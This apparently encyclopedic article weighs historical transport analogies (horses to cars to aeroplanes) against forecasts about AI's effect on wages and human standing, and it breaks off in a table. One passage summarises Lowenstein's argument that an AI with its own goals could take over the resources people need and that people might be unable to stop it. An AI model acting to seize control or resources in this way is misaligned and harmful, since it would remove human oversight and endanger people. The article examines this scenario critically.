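# Historical analogies to AI risk: from horse to motor car and from motor car to aeroplane

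## What the comparisons are and how an argument from analogy works

Historical analogies to AI risk are arguments that use an earlier change in technology to predict what artificial intelligence (AI) will do to people. The possible harms range from lost wages to the loss of human control over AI systems. Writers on AI cite two changes in transport especially often. Between about 1900 and 1960, motor vehicles took over nearly all the work of horses in the United States, and in the same decades the aeroplane went from a twelve-second experimental flight to an ordinary way to travel. Writers draw opposite conclusions from these changes. Some expect people to become as useless as draught horses, while others expect AI to make nearly everyone better off, as the car did.

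### The history in outline

The fullest counts are American, and they show that horses began to disappear only years after the car arrived. *Horses, Mules, and Motor Vehicles* (1925), a US Department of Agriculture bulletin, puts the number of horses outside farms at 2.9 million in 1900 and 3.2 million in 1910. That number fell to 1.7 million by 1920. The number of horses and mules on farms peaked at 26.4 million in 1919, by which time Americans had already registered 7.6 million cars and lorries.

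Tractors were slower to replace horses. Manufacturers sold the first commercial petrol models in 1902, but these weighed nine tonnes or more and few farmers could use them (White, 2008, *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*). American farms had about 246,000 tractors in 1920 and 4.69 million in 1954. By then, tractors outnumbered horses and mules, according to farm census figures reported by Southeast AgNet (2026).

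Orville and Wilbur Wright made their first powered flights in December 1903. Scheduled airlines in the United States carried fewer than 50,000 passengers in 1927. Jet airliners followed, with the British Comet in 1952 and the Boeing 707 in 1958.

| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | US motor vehicles | US airline passengers that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 21.5 million | 8,000 | – |
| 1910 | 24.0 million | 468,500 | – |
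| 1920 | 25.2 million | 9.2 million | – |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 32.5 million | 3.0 million |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | 49.2 million | 19.2 million |
| 1959 | 3.0 million | 71.4 million | 60.3 million |

The animal counts up to 1920 come from the 1925 bulletin, the 1940 count from Csorba's *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (1959), and the last two from the USDA's *Horses and Mules*. The vehicle counts come from the Federal Highway Administration's *State Motor Vehicle Registrations, by Years, 1900–1995* (1997), and the passenger counts from the US Census Bureau's *Transportation Indicators for Motor Vehicles and Airlines* (2003).

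### Four claims from one history

One bleak lesson people draw from these sixty years is that humans become obsolete. Andy Jones, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, compares human workers to the horses in an essay. The computer scientist Yann LeCun compares AI to the jet engine to make a more hopeful point, that dangerous machines become safe through use. Driving also became safer, with American deaths per 100 million vehicle miles falling from 45 in 1909 to 1.5 in 2001.

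Another claim is that fast progress levels off. Aircraft became faster almost every year for half a century, but airliners today cruise at roughly the speed of the Boeing 707. Bowley (2025) uses a transport image for a looser version of this claim in *Faster horses, not trains*, where he writes that successive AI models no longer feel very different to him, although he uses them constantly. This is one user's experience, and it doesn't show whether the models themselves had stopped improving.

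The remaining claim is that new machines make people richer. Michael McKenna makes it in a Washington Times column of 13 May 2026, which covers the whole sequence from horse to car to aeroplane to AI. He writes that the car worried everyone who made a living from raising, training, selling or renting horses. Yet he argues that vastly more people work in transport now than before cars, lorries and aeroplanes, and that people of average means can travel more or less as they like, which once required the money and land to keep a horse. He adds fifteen other innovations, from farming to computers, and concludes that readers should worry less about AI.

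Most of what McKenna reports about transport is true, but the general argument he adds is weak. He argues that each of these advances made life better for all, because otherwise people would not have adopted it. Adoption shows only that the adopters expected to gain. A farmer who bought a tractor made a decision that also affected his horses and the local livery-stable keeper, who had no say in it. McKenna's list also includes weapons, which people have often adopted without intending to make life better for everyone they affect.

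All four claims about the past can be true at once. Americans got richer while their horses disappeared, and road travel became safer per mile while aircraft speed stopped increasing. The claims conflict when someone applies one of these outcomes to AI and ignores the others.

### How an analogy supports a conclusion

In an argument from analogy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes it, a source case resembles a target case in certain known respects. The source also has some further feature, so we infer that the target has that feature too, or one like it. Here the source cases are horses, cars and aeroplanes, and the target is AI. The argument also needs a mapping, which pairs each item in the source with the item that plays the same role in the target. The conclusion may be false even when all the premises are true, so an analogy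 can give it only some degree of support.

*Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different elements, whether or not the elements resemble each other. The pessimist who compares people to horses is comparing the relation of a worker to a cheaper replacement. Objecting that people are not horses therefore misses the point unless the objection names a relevant difference.

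In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse sorted the features of such a comparison in a two-column table, using terms that go back to John Maynard Keynes in 1921. The positive analogy is what the source and target are known to share. Engines and AI systems both do work that living creatures did before, and both improved while they did it. The negative analogy is how the source and target are known to differ. People can own property, vote and learn to keep accounts, which horses could not do. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that the target may or may not turn out to share. The tractor eventually did almost every job a farm horse did, but nobody yet knows whether AI will do almost every job a person does. That feature therefore belongs to the neutral analogy, as does the conclusion that people will share the horses' fate.

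Counting the entries on each side of the table doesn't show whether an analogy holds. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noted that "has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of one colour gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent lines to do so. Hesse's remedy was to look down each column of the table as well as across it. The shared features must be causally connected, within the source case, to the feature that the argument carries over. A single difference can then be enough to defeat the analogy. Physicists once reasoned about heat as if it were a fluid, with great success, until they found that heat is not conserved. Conservation was central to the theory of fluids, so on Hesse's account the analogy had to be abandoned.

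Paul Bartha reworked these conditions in 2010. He requires a clear connection in the source case between the known similarities and the projected one, and no critical difference that would prevent the same connection from holding in the target. Such a difference is a disanalogy in the strict sense, meaning one that bears on the conclusion. Bartha does not require the connection to be causal, and Benjamin Franklin's 1749 prediction shows why. Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and inferred that pointed metal would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the thirteenth, but he could test his prediction by experiment. Nobody can rerun 1900 to 1960 without the tractor, and there is only one AI transition to observe, so a forecast about AI depends much more on knowing what caused what.

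John Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, doubts that any general template, including Bartha's, can separate good analogies from bad ones. In his view, a fact about the two cases justifies each inference. For example, Galileo could infer that the Moon has mountains because light casts shadows there in the same way as on Earth. The dispute matters less here than it does to philosophers of science, because Bartha and Norton would both test the horse comparison by looking at why farmers gave up their horses and what AI systems can do at what cost.

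### Who people are in the horse story

The horse story has several parts that people could play. Let the engine stand for AI in each case.

If AI does to people what engines did to horses, the outlook for people is grim. Owners kept horses to pull things. Once an engine could pull for less than the price of feed and stabling, an owner had no reason to replace a horse that died. Horses could not take up a different trade or own shares in the companies that made tractors.

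If people correspond to the owners in the analogy, the same events are good news. White reports that horses and mules ate more than a fifth of the food they helped to grow, and estimates that the United States would have been almost ten per cent poorer in 1955 without the farm tractor. But some owners did better than others. One farmer with a tractor could work land that had occupied several families in 1900, and millions of people left farming. Many found work in factories and services, but small market towns on the Plains almost disappeared.

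The coachman lost his trade but kept his hands, his eyes and his knowledge of the streets, and he could learn to drive a taxi. If people are in the coachman's position, AI means a hard change of occupation, worst for those too old to make it. McKenna's optimism rests on comparing people to coachmen and passengers. The pedestrian neither sold nor bought horsepower, and found the street more dangerous. Motor vehicles killed 36 people in the United States in 1900 and 12,155 in 1920, including people inside the vehicles. If people are pedestrians, the comparison is about the risk that a machine's users impose on everyone else, rather than about jobs.

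DeLong (2026), in *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*, points out that James Watt promoted "horsepower" as a unit in order to sell steam engines as replacements for horses. But each improvement in the engines' efficiency made coal miners' labour more valuable, until oil replaced coal. Newcomen's engines of about 1750 turned some 0.5 per cent of the heat in their fuel into work, and Watt's engines of 1800 about 2 per cent. So a worker can benefit from a machine for generations and then lose out when another machine replaces it.

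Which of these roles people occupy depends on facts about AI, not on the history of horses. Most importantly, it depends on who owns AI and whether AI is a general substitute, meaning a technology that replaces a worker in nearly all tasks. The answer may differ from person to person. An office clerk whose pension fund holds shares in AI companies is partly in the horse's position and partly in the owner's, and how she fares depends on how much she stands to lose as a worker and gain as a shareholder.

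### Finding the feature that did the work

Hesse's and Bartha's conditions suggest testing every comparison of this kind by identifying the feature that produced the outcome in the source case and then checking whether AI has it.

For more than twenty years after 1902, farmers had tractors that ploughed very well, but most kept their horses. The early tractors were heavy and sat low, so they could not cultivate between rows of growing corn or cotton. White dates the wholesale replacement of the horse from the general-purpose tractor, which International Harvester put on wide sale in 1925 and its competitors soon copied. The timing suggests that the range of jobs a tractor could do mattered more than its strength.

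But the evidence does not isolate a single cause. The number of farm horses had begun to fall before 1925, and USDA statisticians were already blaming motor vehicles of every sort for the horse's declining market value. Tractors were also getting cheaper, and in 1922 Henry Ford cut the price of his small Fordson from $625 to $395. These changes came within a few years of each other, and no experiment separates their effects. The test still gives us a definite question to ask about AI. Can it do nearly everything a worker does, for less than the worker needs to live on, or can it do only part of the job, like a tractor that can only plough?

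The same procedure works on McKenna's column. Cars increased employment because people had to build, drive and mend them and lay the roads. The matching question is whether AI will create jobs that AI cannot do.

A comparison between AI and an earlier machine can be useful even where it fails as a forecast, though some writers hold that AI is too different for any such comparison to help. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that take lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power, and found that many of their uses of the analogy do not depend on close similarity. The nuclear case supplies concepts for describing rivalry between states, and it is useful to know which arms-control measures would not work for AI.

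### Three senses of concentrated control

Whether people gain or lose work is a separate question from who controls the machines. Control is concentrated when a few actors hold decisive power, but that power can be over quite different things.

A few firms control a market when they decide what is on sale and at what price. Hundreds of companies made or sold tractors in the first two decades of the twentieth century. By the early 1930s seven dominated the industry, and together with Ford they made almost all the wheeled tractors sold in the United States up to 1955. A firm can lose this control quickly. Ford had 44 per cent of the market in the 1920s and none in the 1930s, because it needed the factory space for cars.

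Control over a population means the ability to direct or stop what people do, whether or not they agree. A government that could halt any vehicle and read any message would have it. The tractor makers could charge a farmer more, but they had no say in how he voted or where he drove. Such control can also exist without firms that have pricing power, since a police state can buy its equipment from firms that compete fiercely with one another.

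Control over rival states means that one country or alliance has a capability that others can neither match nor resist. Atomic weapons are the usual example. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have handed dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. According to one study in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as a way to entrench American dominance.

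McKenna's column shows the problem with confusing these meanings. He grants that whoever controls the heights of the new economy will probably be "very rich and very powerful", then asks who cares whether other people get rich. His question addresses the wealth but not the power. If the power is over a market, customers can at least hope for a competitor, as tractor buyers could when Ford came back in 1937. Cheaper goods are a much weaker answer when someone holds power over a population or over other countries.

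## The argument that people are in the position of the horses

Writers who put people in the horses' place argue roughly that an employer keeps a worker, as a farmer keeps a horse, as long as the work is worth more than it costs. If a machine becomes able to do nearly all of that work and gets cheaper every year, the price of the work falls until it no longer covers food and shelter for the horse or the worker. Moving to a new industry doesn't help, because the machine can do the new jobs as well. An article in Commonweal grants that people can retrain for all kinds of jobs, while horses can only pull and carry, but it bases its analogy on the similarity between the engine and AI.

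### Leontief's tractors

The economist Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in 1973, made the comparison famous. *Learning more from horse employment history*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, dates it to 1966 but gives no source for that date. Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, an article based on his testimony to a committee of Congress, used horses to show that rising labour productivity does not prove that workers' jobs are safe. Labour productivity is output divided by the number of workers, or by the hours they work. If tractors replace horses while the harvest stays the same size, output per horse rises because there are fewer horses to divide by, and output per tractor falls. Telephone operators' productivity likewise rose as automatic switchboards replaced them, and would become infinite when the last operator left.

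Leontief took the argument further in a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which Fabius Maximus (2015), a politics website, reprints. He wrote that earlier machines had replaced muscle and people then earned more by guiding them, but computers were now taking over the guiding. Workers could keep their jobs for a while by accepting lower pay, just as a farmer could put off buying a tractor by feeding his horses less oats. This could not last, because tractors could keep improving without limit and a horse needs some food to live. That need sets the upkeep threshold, the value of output below which a worker or animal does not earn the cost of its maintenance.

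Leontief thought creative imagination was the one human faculty that machines could not replace. By his own account, it would protect few people's wages, because only a few outstanding people's imagination "acquires common currency".

He held that the market would treat people like horses if nobody intervened, but he thought people could intervene and did not expect them to end as the horses did. Human beings can reason and vote, he wrote in 1979, and he wanted them to use their votes to get shorter working hours and an income that did not depend on wages. In the 1983 chapter he joked that Congress could have put 20 million unemployed horses out to pasture by charging the cost to the military budget.

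### What happened to unemployment after 1982

In *Scientific American* in September 1982, Leontief wrote of a "chronic increase in unemployment" from one business cycle to the next. The American unemployment rate was above 10 per cent from that month until June 1983. *Leontief and his German period* (Hagemann, 2021) quotes him writing in 1983 that the spectre of technological unemployment had returned and that this time it would "not retreat".

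Unemployment fell back within a few years. The Conversable Economist blog points out that the monthly rate was at or below 5.5 per cent for stretches of the late 1980s, the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, and again from February 2015. Median real wages did not fall, although *Learning more from horse employment history* puts them barely above their 1979 level. Conversable Economist does credit Leontief with foreseeing that incomes would become more unequal and that low-skilled workers would have fewer opportunities.

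Leontief's modelling predicted less disruption than his rhetoric suggested. In *The future impact of automation on workers* (1986), he and Duchin traced the effects of computers through 89 sectors and 53 occupations. They concluded that automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000 if the economy made a smooth transition. They had counted the workers needed to build the new equipment, whom the comparison with horses leaves out.

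The failed forecast shows that the computers of the 1980s and 1990s were not general substitutes for people, but it doesn't show what would happen if such a substitute arrived. However, compatibility with every failed forecast should not count in an argument's favor, and many economists lost patience with this one. According to the New York Times column *Jobs threatened by machines* (2016), most economists still rejected the analogy, but the consensus was weakening.

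### Clark, Grey and Tegmark

People have made similar failed forecasts about horses. A horse towing a canal boat can move about fifty times as much weight as one pulling a cart, so some observers expected canals to put horses out of work. Railways looked like a greater threat, as the number of coaches running daily between Liverpool and Manchester fell from twenty-nine in early 1830 to one by 1833. Yet *Learning more from horse employment history* reports that the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, because railway passengers and freight still had to get to and from the station.

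In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark counted 3.25 million working horses in England at their peak in 1901, long after the steam engine was introduced, and fewer than two million by 1924. He restated Leontief's point about oats as a point about wages. Owners would have gone on using every horse at a low enough wage, but that wage had fallen below the cost of the horse's feed. Economists who reply that there will always be some demand for human work may therefore be right without having answered the argument, because the demand must be strong enough to pay for a person's upkeep.

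The argument reached a much larger audience in August 2014 with *Humans Need Not Apply*, a fifteen-minute internet film by the video maker CGP Grey. Mic's *A Simple Video Explains Exactly Why We All Need to Worry* quotes his claim that "mechanical muscles" had pushed horses out of the economy and that "mechanical minds" would do the same to people. Fortune's *Bots already run the N.Y. Stock Exchange. My job may be next* (2014) reported that he placed people where horses stood in 1915, the year he gives for their peak. He also said that no law of economics makes better technology produce more and better jobs for horses, though people accept such a law without question when it is about humans.

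One viewer objected, in a comment preserved on HN Theater, that horses were never workers but tools that workers used. This is true, and it matters a good deal for who receives the income when a machine takes over, but less for the decision to buy the machine. An employer compares the total cost of each available way to do a job, as Leontief wrote in 1983, and wages are part of that cost just as feed is.

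The physicist Max Tegmark credits Clark for the comparison in *Life 3.0* (2017) and presents it as a conversation, which Quotewise reproduces. Two horses are looking at an early motor car in 1900, and one worries about technological unemployment. The other replies that steam engines and trains took their ancestors' jobs too, that horses now have more and better jobs than ever, and that there will surely be new jobs nobody has imagined yet. A horse in Grey's film reasons in much the same way. The second horse's prediction is false, even though everything it says about the past is true. A reader who laughs at the horse's reasoning therefore needs some reason to trust the same inference about people, beyond the fact that it has worked so far.

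RethinkX's *What do you mean by this time we are the horses* tries to explain why retraining has worked in the past. Each earlier machine could do only some tasks, so displaced workers could retrain for others. A machine that can also learn the new tasks leaves them nothing to retrain for. On this view, the pessimistic forecast is correct despite the past record, because the new machines differ from the earlier ones.

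### How steady progress can cause a sudden replacement

*Horses*, a five-minute talk by Jones from the summer of 2025, which he published on 8 December that year, adds an argument about timing. Suppose a machine can do some unit of work, such as ploughing an acre, at a cost C, and a horse can do it at a constant cost H. The machine improves at a steady rate, so C falls by the same proportion every decade. As long as C is above H, an owner who cares only about cost buys no machines, however far C has fallen. Once C drops below H, he has no reason to replace a horse that dies. Someone who watched only the number of horses would see no change for a very long time and then a collapse, although the machine had improved at the same rate throughout.

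Jones says that engines got 20 per cent better each decade for 200 years, which compounds to about a 38-fold improvement. The rate is believable for the early period, since the efficiencies DeLong gives for Newcomen's and Watt's engines imply an improvement of about 32 per cent a decade between 1750 and 1800. If an engine at first cost eight times as much as a horse for the same work, improving by 20 per cent a decade would make their costs equal after about 114 years. The engine would still be 20 per cent more expensive ten years before that point, and 17 per cent cheaper ten years after it.

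Engines became cheaper than horses at different times on different farms and for different jobs. Horses kept their advantage longer on farms with cheap pasture and small fields than on those with expensive feed and large fields, and ploughing was easier to mechanise than cultivating between rows. If the most expensive horse work cost twice as much as the cheapest, an engine improving by 20 per cent a decade would take 38 years to go from undercutting the horse in the most expensive job to undercutting it in all of them. A machine whose cost halved every year would take one year. How sudden a replacement is therefore depends on how much the incumbent's costs vary between jobs and how quickly the machine's cost falls.

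The horse figures fit the slower picture. Jones says 90 per cent of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950, but the number counted on farms fell by about 70 per cent between 1920 and 1950, and did not fall by nearly 90 per cent until about 1960. Jones also treats two centuries of engines as one machine getting steadily better. But the general-purpose tractor was a change of design, and nobody could have predicted its date from a curve of fuel efficiency.

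The incumbent's cost also changes. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, as engines reduced the number of animals that needed feeding, which made horses cheaper to keep. In a discussion under *Learning more from horse employment history*, its author suggests that this did not save horses because stabling, veterinary care and the farmer's own time had not become cheaper in the same way. AI might lower the cost of many more of the things people live on, which would lower the upkeep threshold too.

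The author sketches a simple model in which workers need equipment, and investors choose between equipment for people and fully automatic machines. If the technology that assists people improves quickly enough, wages can stay above subsistence indefinitely. If it improves by 1 or 2 per cent a year while full automation improves by 10 per cent or more, investors put less and less into equipping people, and human labour eventually becomes obsolete. These growth rates are illustrative rather than estimated, so the model shows which rates to measure but does not predict the outcome.

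### Testing the chess figures

Jones's other example is computer chess. He says that programs gained 50 Elo points a year for forty years from 1985. In 2000 a human grandmaster could expect to win 90 per cent of games against a computer, and ten years later the same grandmaster would lose 90 per cent.

Elo points measure playing strength, and only the difference between two players' ratings matters. If a player is D points ahead of an opponent, the formula gives an expected score of

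E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. Equal players have D = 0 and an expected score of 50 per cent. For an expected score of 90 per cent, 10^(−D/400) has to equal one ninth, which makes D about 382. So Jones's grandmaster was 382 points ahead in 2000. The table follows that lead backwards and forwards at 50 points a year, with the grandmaster's own strength unchanged.

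| Year | Grandmaster's lead over the computer | Grandmaster's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1,132 points | 99.9% |
| 2000 | 382 points | 90% |
| 2005 | 132 points | 68% |
| 2010 | −118 points | 34% |
| 2015 | −368 points | 11% |

After ten years the grandmaster still scores about 34 per cent, rather than 10. For the grandmaster's score to fall from 90 per cent to 10 per cent, the computer has to gain 764 points (twice 382), which takes a little over fifteen years at Jones's rate. To do it in ten years, the computer would have to gain 76 points a year. Jones's starting date is also doubtful, since IBM's computer Deep Blue had already beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997.

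This correction does not change the shape of Jones's argument. The grandmaster's expected score falls by ten percentage points in the fifteen years before 2000 and by nearly eighty in the fifteen years after, while the program improves at the same rate throughout. *step changes from steady progress*, a set of notes on Jones's essay, concludes that someone who has seen only the flat part of the curve will overestimate how much time is left. But Jones overstates the pace. The reversal in chess takes one and a half times as long as he says, and the fall in horse numbers took about twice as long.

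A machine can overtake people in skill without pushing the price of their work below their upkeep, provided that the buyer wants a person to do it. For farm horses, the two happened together. In chess, computers now play far better than any grandmaster, but grandmasters still earn money because spectators and opponents want a human player. The few jobs left for horses, such as racing and pony rides, are of the same kind.

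### What Jones saw at Anthropic

Jones's evidence about AI itself comes mostly from his own work. He was one of the first researchers at Anthropic, and much of his job in 2024 was answering technical questions from new staff. He and other long-serving colleagues answered about 4,000 a month. In December the company's model, Claude, became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, Jones was getting 80 per cent fewer questions, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month. He estimates that Claude costs a thousandth of what he does and, for each word thought or written, less than the cheapest human labour on Earth. Conffab's *Horses* (2025) describes his chart as showing Claude's answers rising sharply from October 2024 and overtaking the human ones early in 2025.

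He contrasts this with global spending on AI data centres, which he puts at the equivalent of 2 per cent of American GDP a year. That spending had been doubling steadily for some years, whereas his own replacement at this task took half a year.

Even if Claude had taken over all 4,000 questions a month that the old staff used to answer, at least 26,000 of its 30,000 would be extra. Cheaper answers led to more questions, just as cheaper transport on the canals led to more freight. The extra freight meant more work for horses because they pulled the canal boats, but the extra questions at Anthropic went to Claude and brought no more work to Jones. RethinkX predicts this result when a machine can do both the new tasks and the old ones.

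This is good evidence that one task can cross the threshold within months, but weaker evidence about whole jobs. Jones notes that answering questions was only part of his job, and he does not report that he or anyone else lost pay or employment over it. His employer builds the model and could adopt it faster than most firms. He hopes people will get the two decades he thinks the horses had, but expects far less. His corrected historical figures would allow more time, but AI's cost may be falling much faster than the engine's ever did.

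### From lost wages to lost lives

The economic claim discussed so far is that human labour will lose its price. Some writers also use the horses to support an existential claim, that the human population will shrink or that people will lose their standing, meaning their power to decide what happens to them. American horses suffered both losses. The second followed from the first in their case because they had no income apart from their work and no way to object, and because their owners decided how many to breed. Even then, the arrival of a tractor did not kill most of them. *Learning more from horse employment history* quotes figures showing that only 6 per cent of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from American farms in 1940 went to federally inspected slaughterhouses. Many farmers kept their old animals and did not replace them.

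The fullest existential version is a working paper on the obsolescence of the horse by Matthew Lowenstein, a historian of modern China at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford. He presented it there in 2022 or later. Lowenstein describes about 6,000 years in which human progress nearly always raised the demand for horses. Even the early railways raised it, and people who had predicted the end of the horse looked foolish until the twentieth century. Lowenstein adds the idea of opportunity cost, the value of whatever else could be done with the same resources. People were fond of horses, and still keep some for pleasure, but they were not fond enough to set aside huge areas of land for ever to grow their feed. An AI with its own goals would be under the same pressure to use the resources that people live on, even if it felt no hostility towards them.

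Leontief compares AI to the tractor and the employer to the farmer, whereas Lowenstein compares AI to the farmer. Tractors never decided how to use a field, so the history of engines gives no evidence that AI will be in a position to make such decisions, even if AI's costs follow that history closely. The existential claim therefore needs further premises. AI systems must have goals of their own that give human welfare too little weight or none. They must also control land, energy and other resources, and have more valuable uses for them than keeping people alive. Finally, people must be unable to stop them. Lowenstein argues that neither trade based on comparative advantage nor competition between several superintelligent systems would protect people, and he recommends slowing or halting work on advanced AI. The history of horses supports one of his premises, that affection may not be enough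 when upkeep is expensive, but the premises about goals and control need evidence from AI itself.

The same result could also come about without any AI that has its own goals. If a small group of people owned the machines and no longer needed anyone else's work, they would be in the position of the farmers who no longer needed horses. Everyone else would depend on other income, the owners' goodwill, or political power. Leontief relied on the last of these when he pointed out that people can vote. His answer assumes that a majority can still make a government act for it when nobody needs its labour. The history of horses is no evidence either way on this assumption, because horses never had a vote.

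## The argument that people are the owners and drivers

Economists who reject the comparison with horses usually say that people are more like the horses' owners and drivers than the horses. People drove, repaired and owned the tractors that replaced horses, and ate the cheaper food that resulted. On this view, AI is one more machine for people to use, and wages will rise as each person produces more.

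Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, give the historical case. In 1821 the economist David Ricardo concluded that machinery could make part of the population redundant, but he was badly wrong. The machines of his time could replace only a few human activities. They also created work for mechanics, and the new factories needed supervisors and accountants. More importantly, inventors developed new products, so the children of displaced handloom weavers could become engineers or telegraph operators.

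Mokyr and colleagues cite an estimate that British wages rose slowly, by less than 30 per cent between the 1780s and the mid-1850s. Factories destroyed the weavers' trade within about a generation. They expect the next transition to be painful for some workers too, and think governments may have to top up some people's wages. But because of comparative advantage, they expect most people to have useful work even when robots are far more capable than they are now.

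### What comparative advantage guarantees

A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less other output to do that task than another producer would. It can have this advantage even if it is worse at every task. The LessWrong essay on horse employment used in the previous section illustrates this with a farmer who has one horse and one tractor.

| | Ploughing in a day | Or hauling in a day | Haulage given up per acre ploughed |
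|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 1 acre | 5 ton-miles | 5 ton-miles |
| Tractor | 5 acres | 50 ton-miles | 10 ton-miles |

The tractor is better at both jobs, but the horse gives up less haulage for each acre it ploughs, so it has the comparative advantage in ploughing. Suppose the farmer has three acres to plough each day and can sell any haulage he has time for. The tractor alone would spend three fifths of the day ploughing and then haul 20 ton-miles. If the horse ploughs one of the acres, the tractor finishes ploughing sooner and hauls 30. Keeping the horse gains the farmer 10 ton-miles a day, twice what the horse could haul if it hauled all day.

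But the farmer also has to feed and stable the horse. Suppose this costs 60 cents a day and the horse hauls 10 ton-miles a day. If haulage sells for 10 cents a ton-mile, the horse brings in a dollar a day, so the farmer keeps the horse. If other people's tractors push the price down to 4 cents, the horse brings in only 40 cents and he gets rid of it, even though its comparative advantage in ploughing hasn't changed.

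Mokyr and colleagues call it "nonsensical" to suppose that machines could have both an absolute and a comparative advantage in everything. They are right arithmetically, because if a tractor gives up less ploughing than a horse for each ton-mile it hauls, it must give up more haulage for each acre it ploughs. People will therefore have something useful to do, but the work may not pay enough to live on and, as *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out, there may be fewer jobs than people who want them.

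In the example, a horse that ploughs an acre saves a fifth of a tractor's day, so no farmer will pay more for that acre than a fifth of the price of hiring a tractor for the day. As long as tractors are scarce, that could be good pay. The economist Noah Smith relies on a shortage of this kind in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He says that people could keep well-paid work however good AI gets, if something limits the total amount of AI but doesn't limit people.

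Computer chips could be such a limit, but a loose one. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* includes an estimate from October 2026 that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million copies of a leading AI model at once. Epoch AI also finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. If a worker can earn no more than the cost of the AI that would replace her, her maximum wage is falling quickly for any task AI can already do.

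### How people differ from horses

Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), concede more to the pessimists. Economists often accuse people who fear automation of the "lump of labour fallacy", the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do. Brynjolfsson and McAfee imagine someone in the early 1900s accusing pessimists about horses of a "lump of equine labor fallacy". That person would have been as wrong as the second horse in Tegmark's conversation. They also reject the usual reason for optimism, that human wants are unlimited, because demand for transport has grown enormously since the early 1900s but has created almost no work for horses.

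In their view, people are protected because some wants involve other people. Theatregoers go to see human ability, and regulars at a bar go partly for the hospitality. In 2015 they could also say that people were better than machines at clearing tables, using common sense and having useful new ideas, and they expected machines to need at least another decade to take over human labour. They admitted that there might eventually be too little work of either kind.

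The blogger Maxwell Tabarrok is more confident. In *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* (2025), he dismissed the idea that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work a person can, would cost nothing to run. One commenter objected that it only has to cost less than keeping a person alive. Many others asked him about the horses, and he replied a month later.

His reply, *What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025), gives three differences between people and horses. People and AI are imperfect substitutes, whereas horses and engines were nearly perfect ones. People can use new technology and equipment, but a horse can't drive a tractor. And people own the AI systems, so they will receive the gains and spend part of them on things that people make.

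### A model in which wages fall

Tabarrok was replying partly to Matthew Barnett, then writing for the research group Epoch AI. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, starts from a standard equation for the output of an economy:

Y = A K^a L^(1−a)

Here Y is output, K is capital (buildings, machines and other equipment), L is labour, and A is the level of technology. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, and economists often set it at about one third. In a competitive market, employers pay workers what one more worker would add to output. That makes the wage

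w = (1−a) A (K/L)^a

so wages depend on technology and on how much capital there is for each worker.

Now suppose that AI is a perfect substitute for people, so that adding AI systems is the same as adding workers. If AI multiplies the effective supply of labour by ten and nothing else changes, each worker has a tenth of the capital. With a = 1/3, output rises to 4.6 times its old level, but the wage falls to (1/10)^(1/3), or about 46 per cent, of what it was, so everyone who lives on wages is poorer.

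Growth in capital or technology can undo the fall, as the same formula shows.

| What else changes when effective labour grows tenfold | Wage compared with before |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| Capital doubles | 58% |
| Capital grows fivefold | 79% |
| Capital grows tenfold | 100% |
| Technology (A) doubles, capital stays the same | 93% |
| Technology doubles and capital grows tenfold | 200% |

Without new capital, A has to rise by 115 per cent to restore the wage. That takes 39 years if technology improves by 2 per cent a year, and about eight years at 10 per cent. The number of AI systems may grow again in the meantime, and capital or technology would then have to catch up again.

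Barnett thinks AI could grow faster than physical infrastructure for a time, since the world's computing power doubles every few years and nobody could double the American railway network that quickly. But he accepts that AI would also help build factories and do research, and finds it plausible that wages would keep rising for many years.

Barnett's pessimism is about the long run, when he expects land and energy to limit output. If output also depends on a fixed amount of land, with an exponent of, say, 0.1, then multiplying both labour and capital by ten lowers the wage by about a fifth, and multiplying both by a thousand halves it. Better technology can offset this, but not for ever. Barnett calculates that even 1 per cent growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He guesses there is a one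 in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within a century.

### How similar AI has to be

Tabarrok first objects to the assumption that AI is a perfect substitute for people. To be one, an AI system would have to replace the same number of people in every job, not just be able to do every job. If it can replace 1,000 software engineers but only two economists, it is an imperfect substitute, and it is more efficient to use it for software and leave more of the economics to people.

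Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is infinite for perfect substitutes. Tabarrok reports that the elasticity between high-skilled and low-skilled workers is just under 2. He argues that AI differs from people far more than people differ from each other, so it is unlikely to be a perfect substitute for them.

The wage model can include this. Let effective labour combine people and AI with an elasticity of σ, and suppose that people do all the work at first. If AI then multiplies effective labour by ten while capital and the number of people stay the same, the wage changes by a factor of

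10^(1/σ − a)

The 1/σ comes from people becoming scarce compared with AI, which makes the tasks they are relatively good at more valuable. The −a comes from everyone having less capital to work with. The table uses a = 1/3 again.

| Elasticity between people and AI (σ) | Wage compared with before | Share of output paid to people as wages (67% before) |
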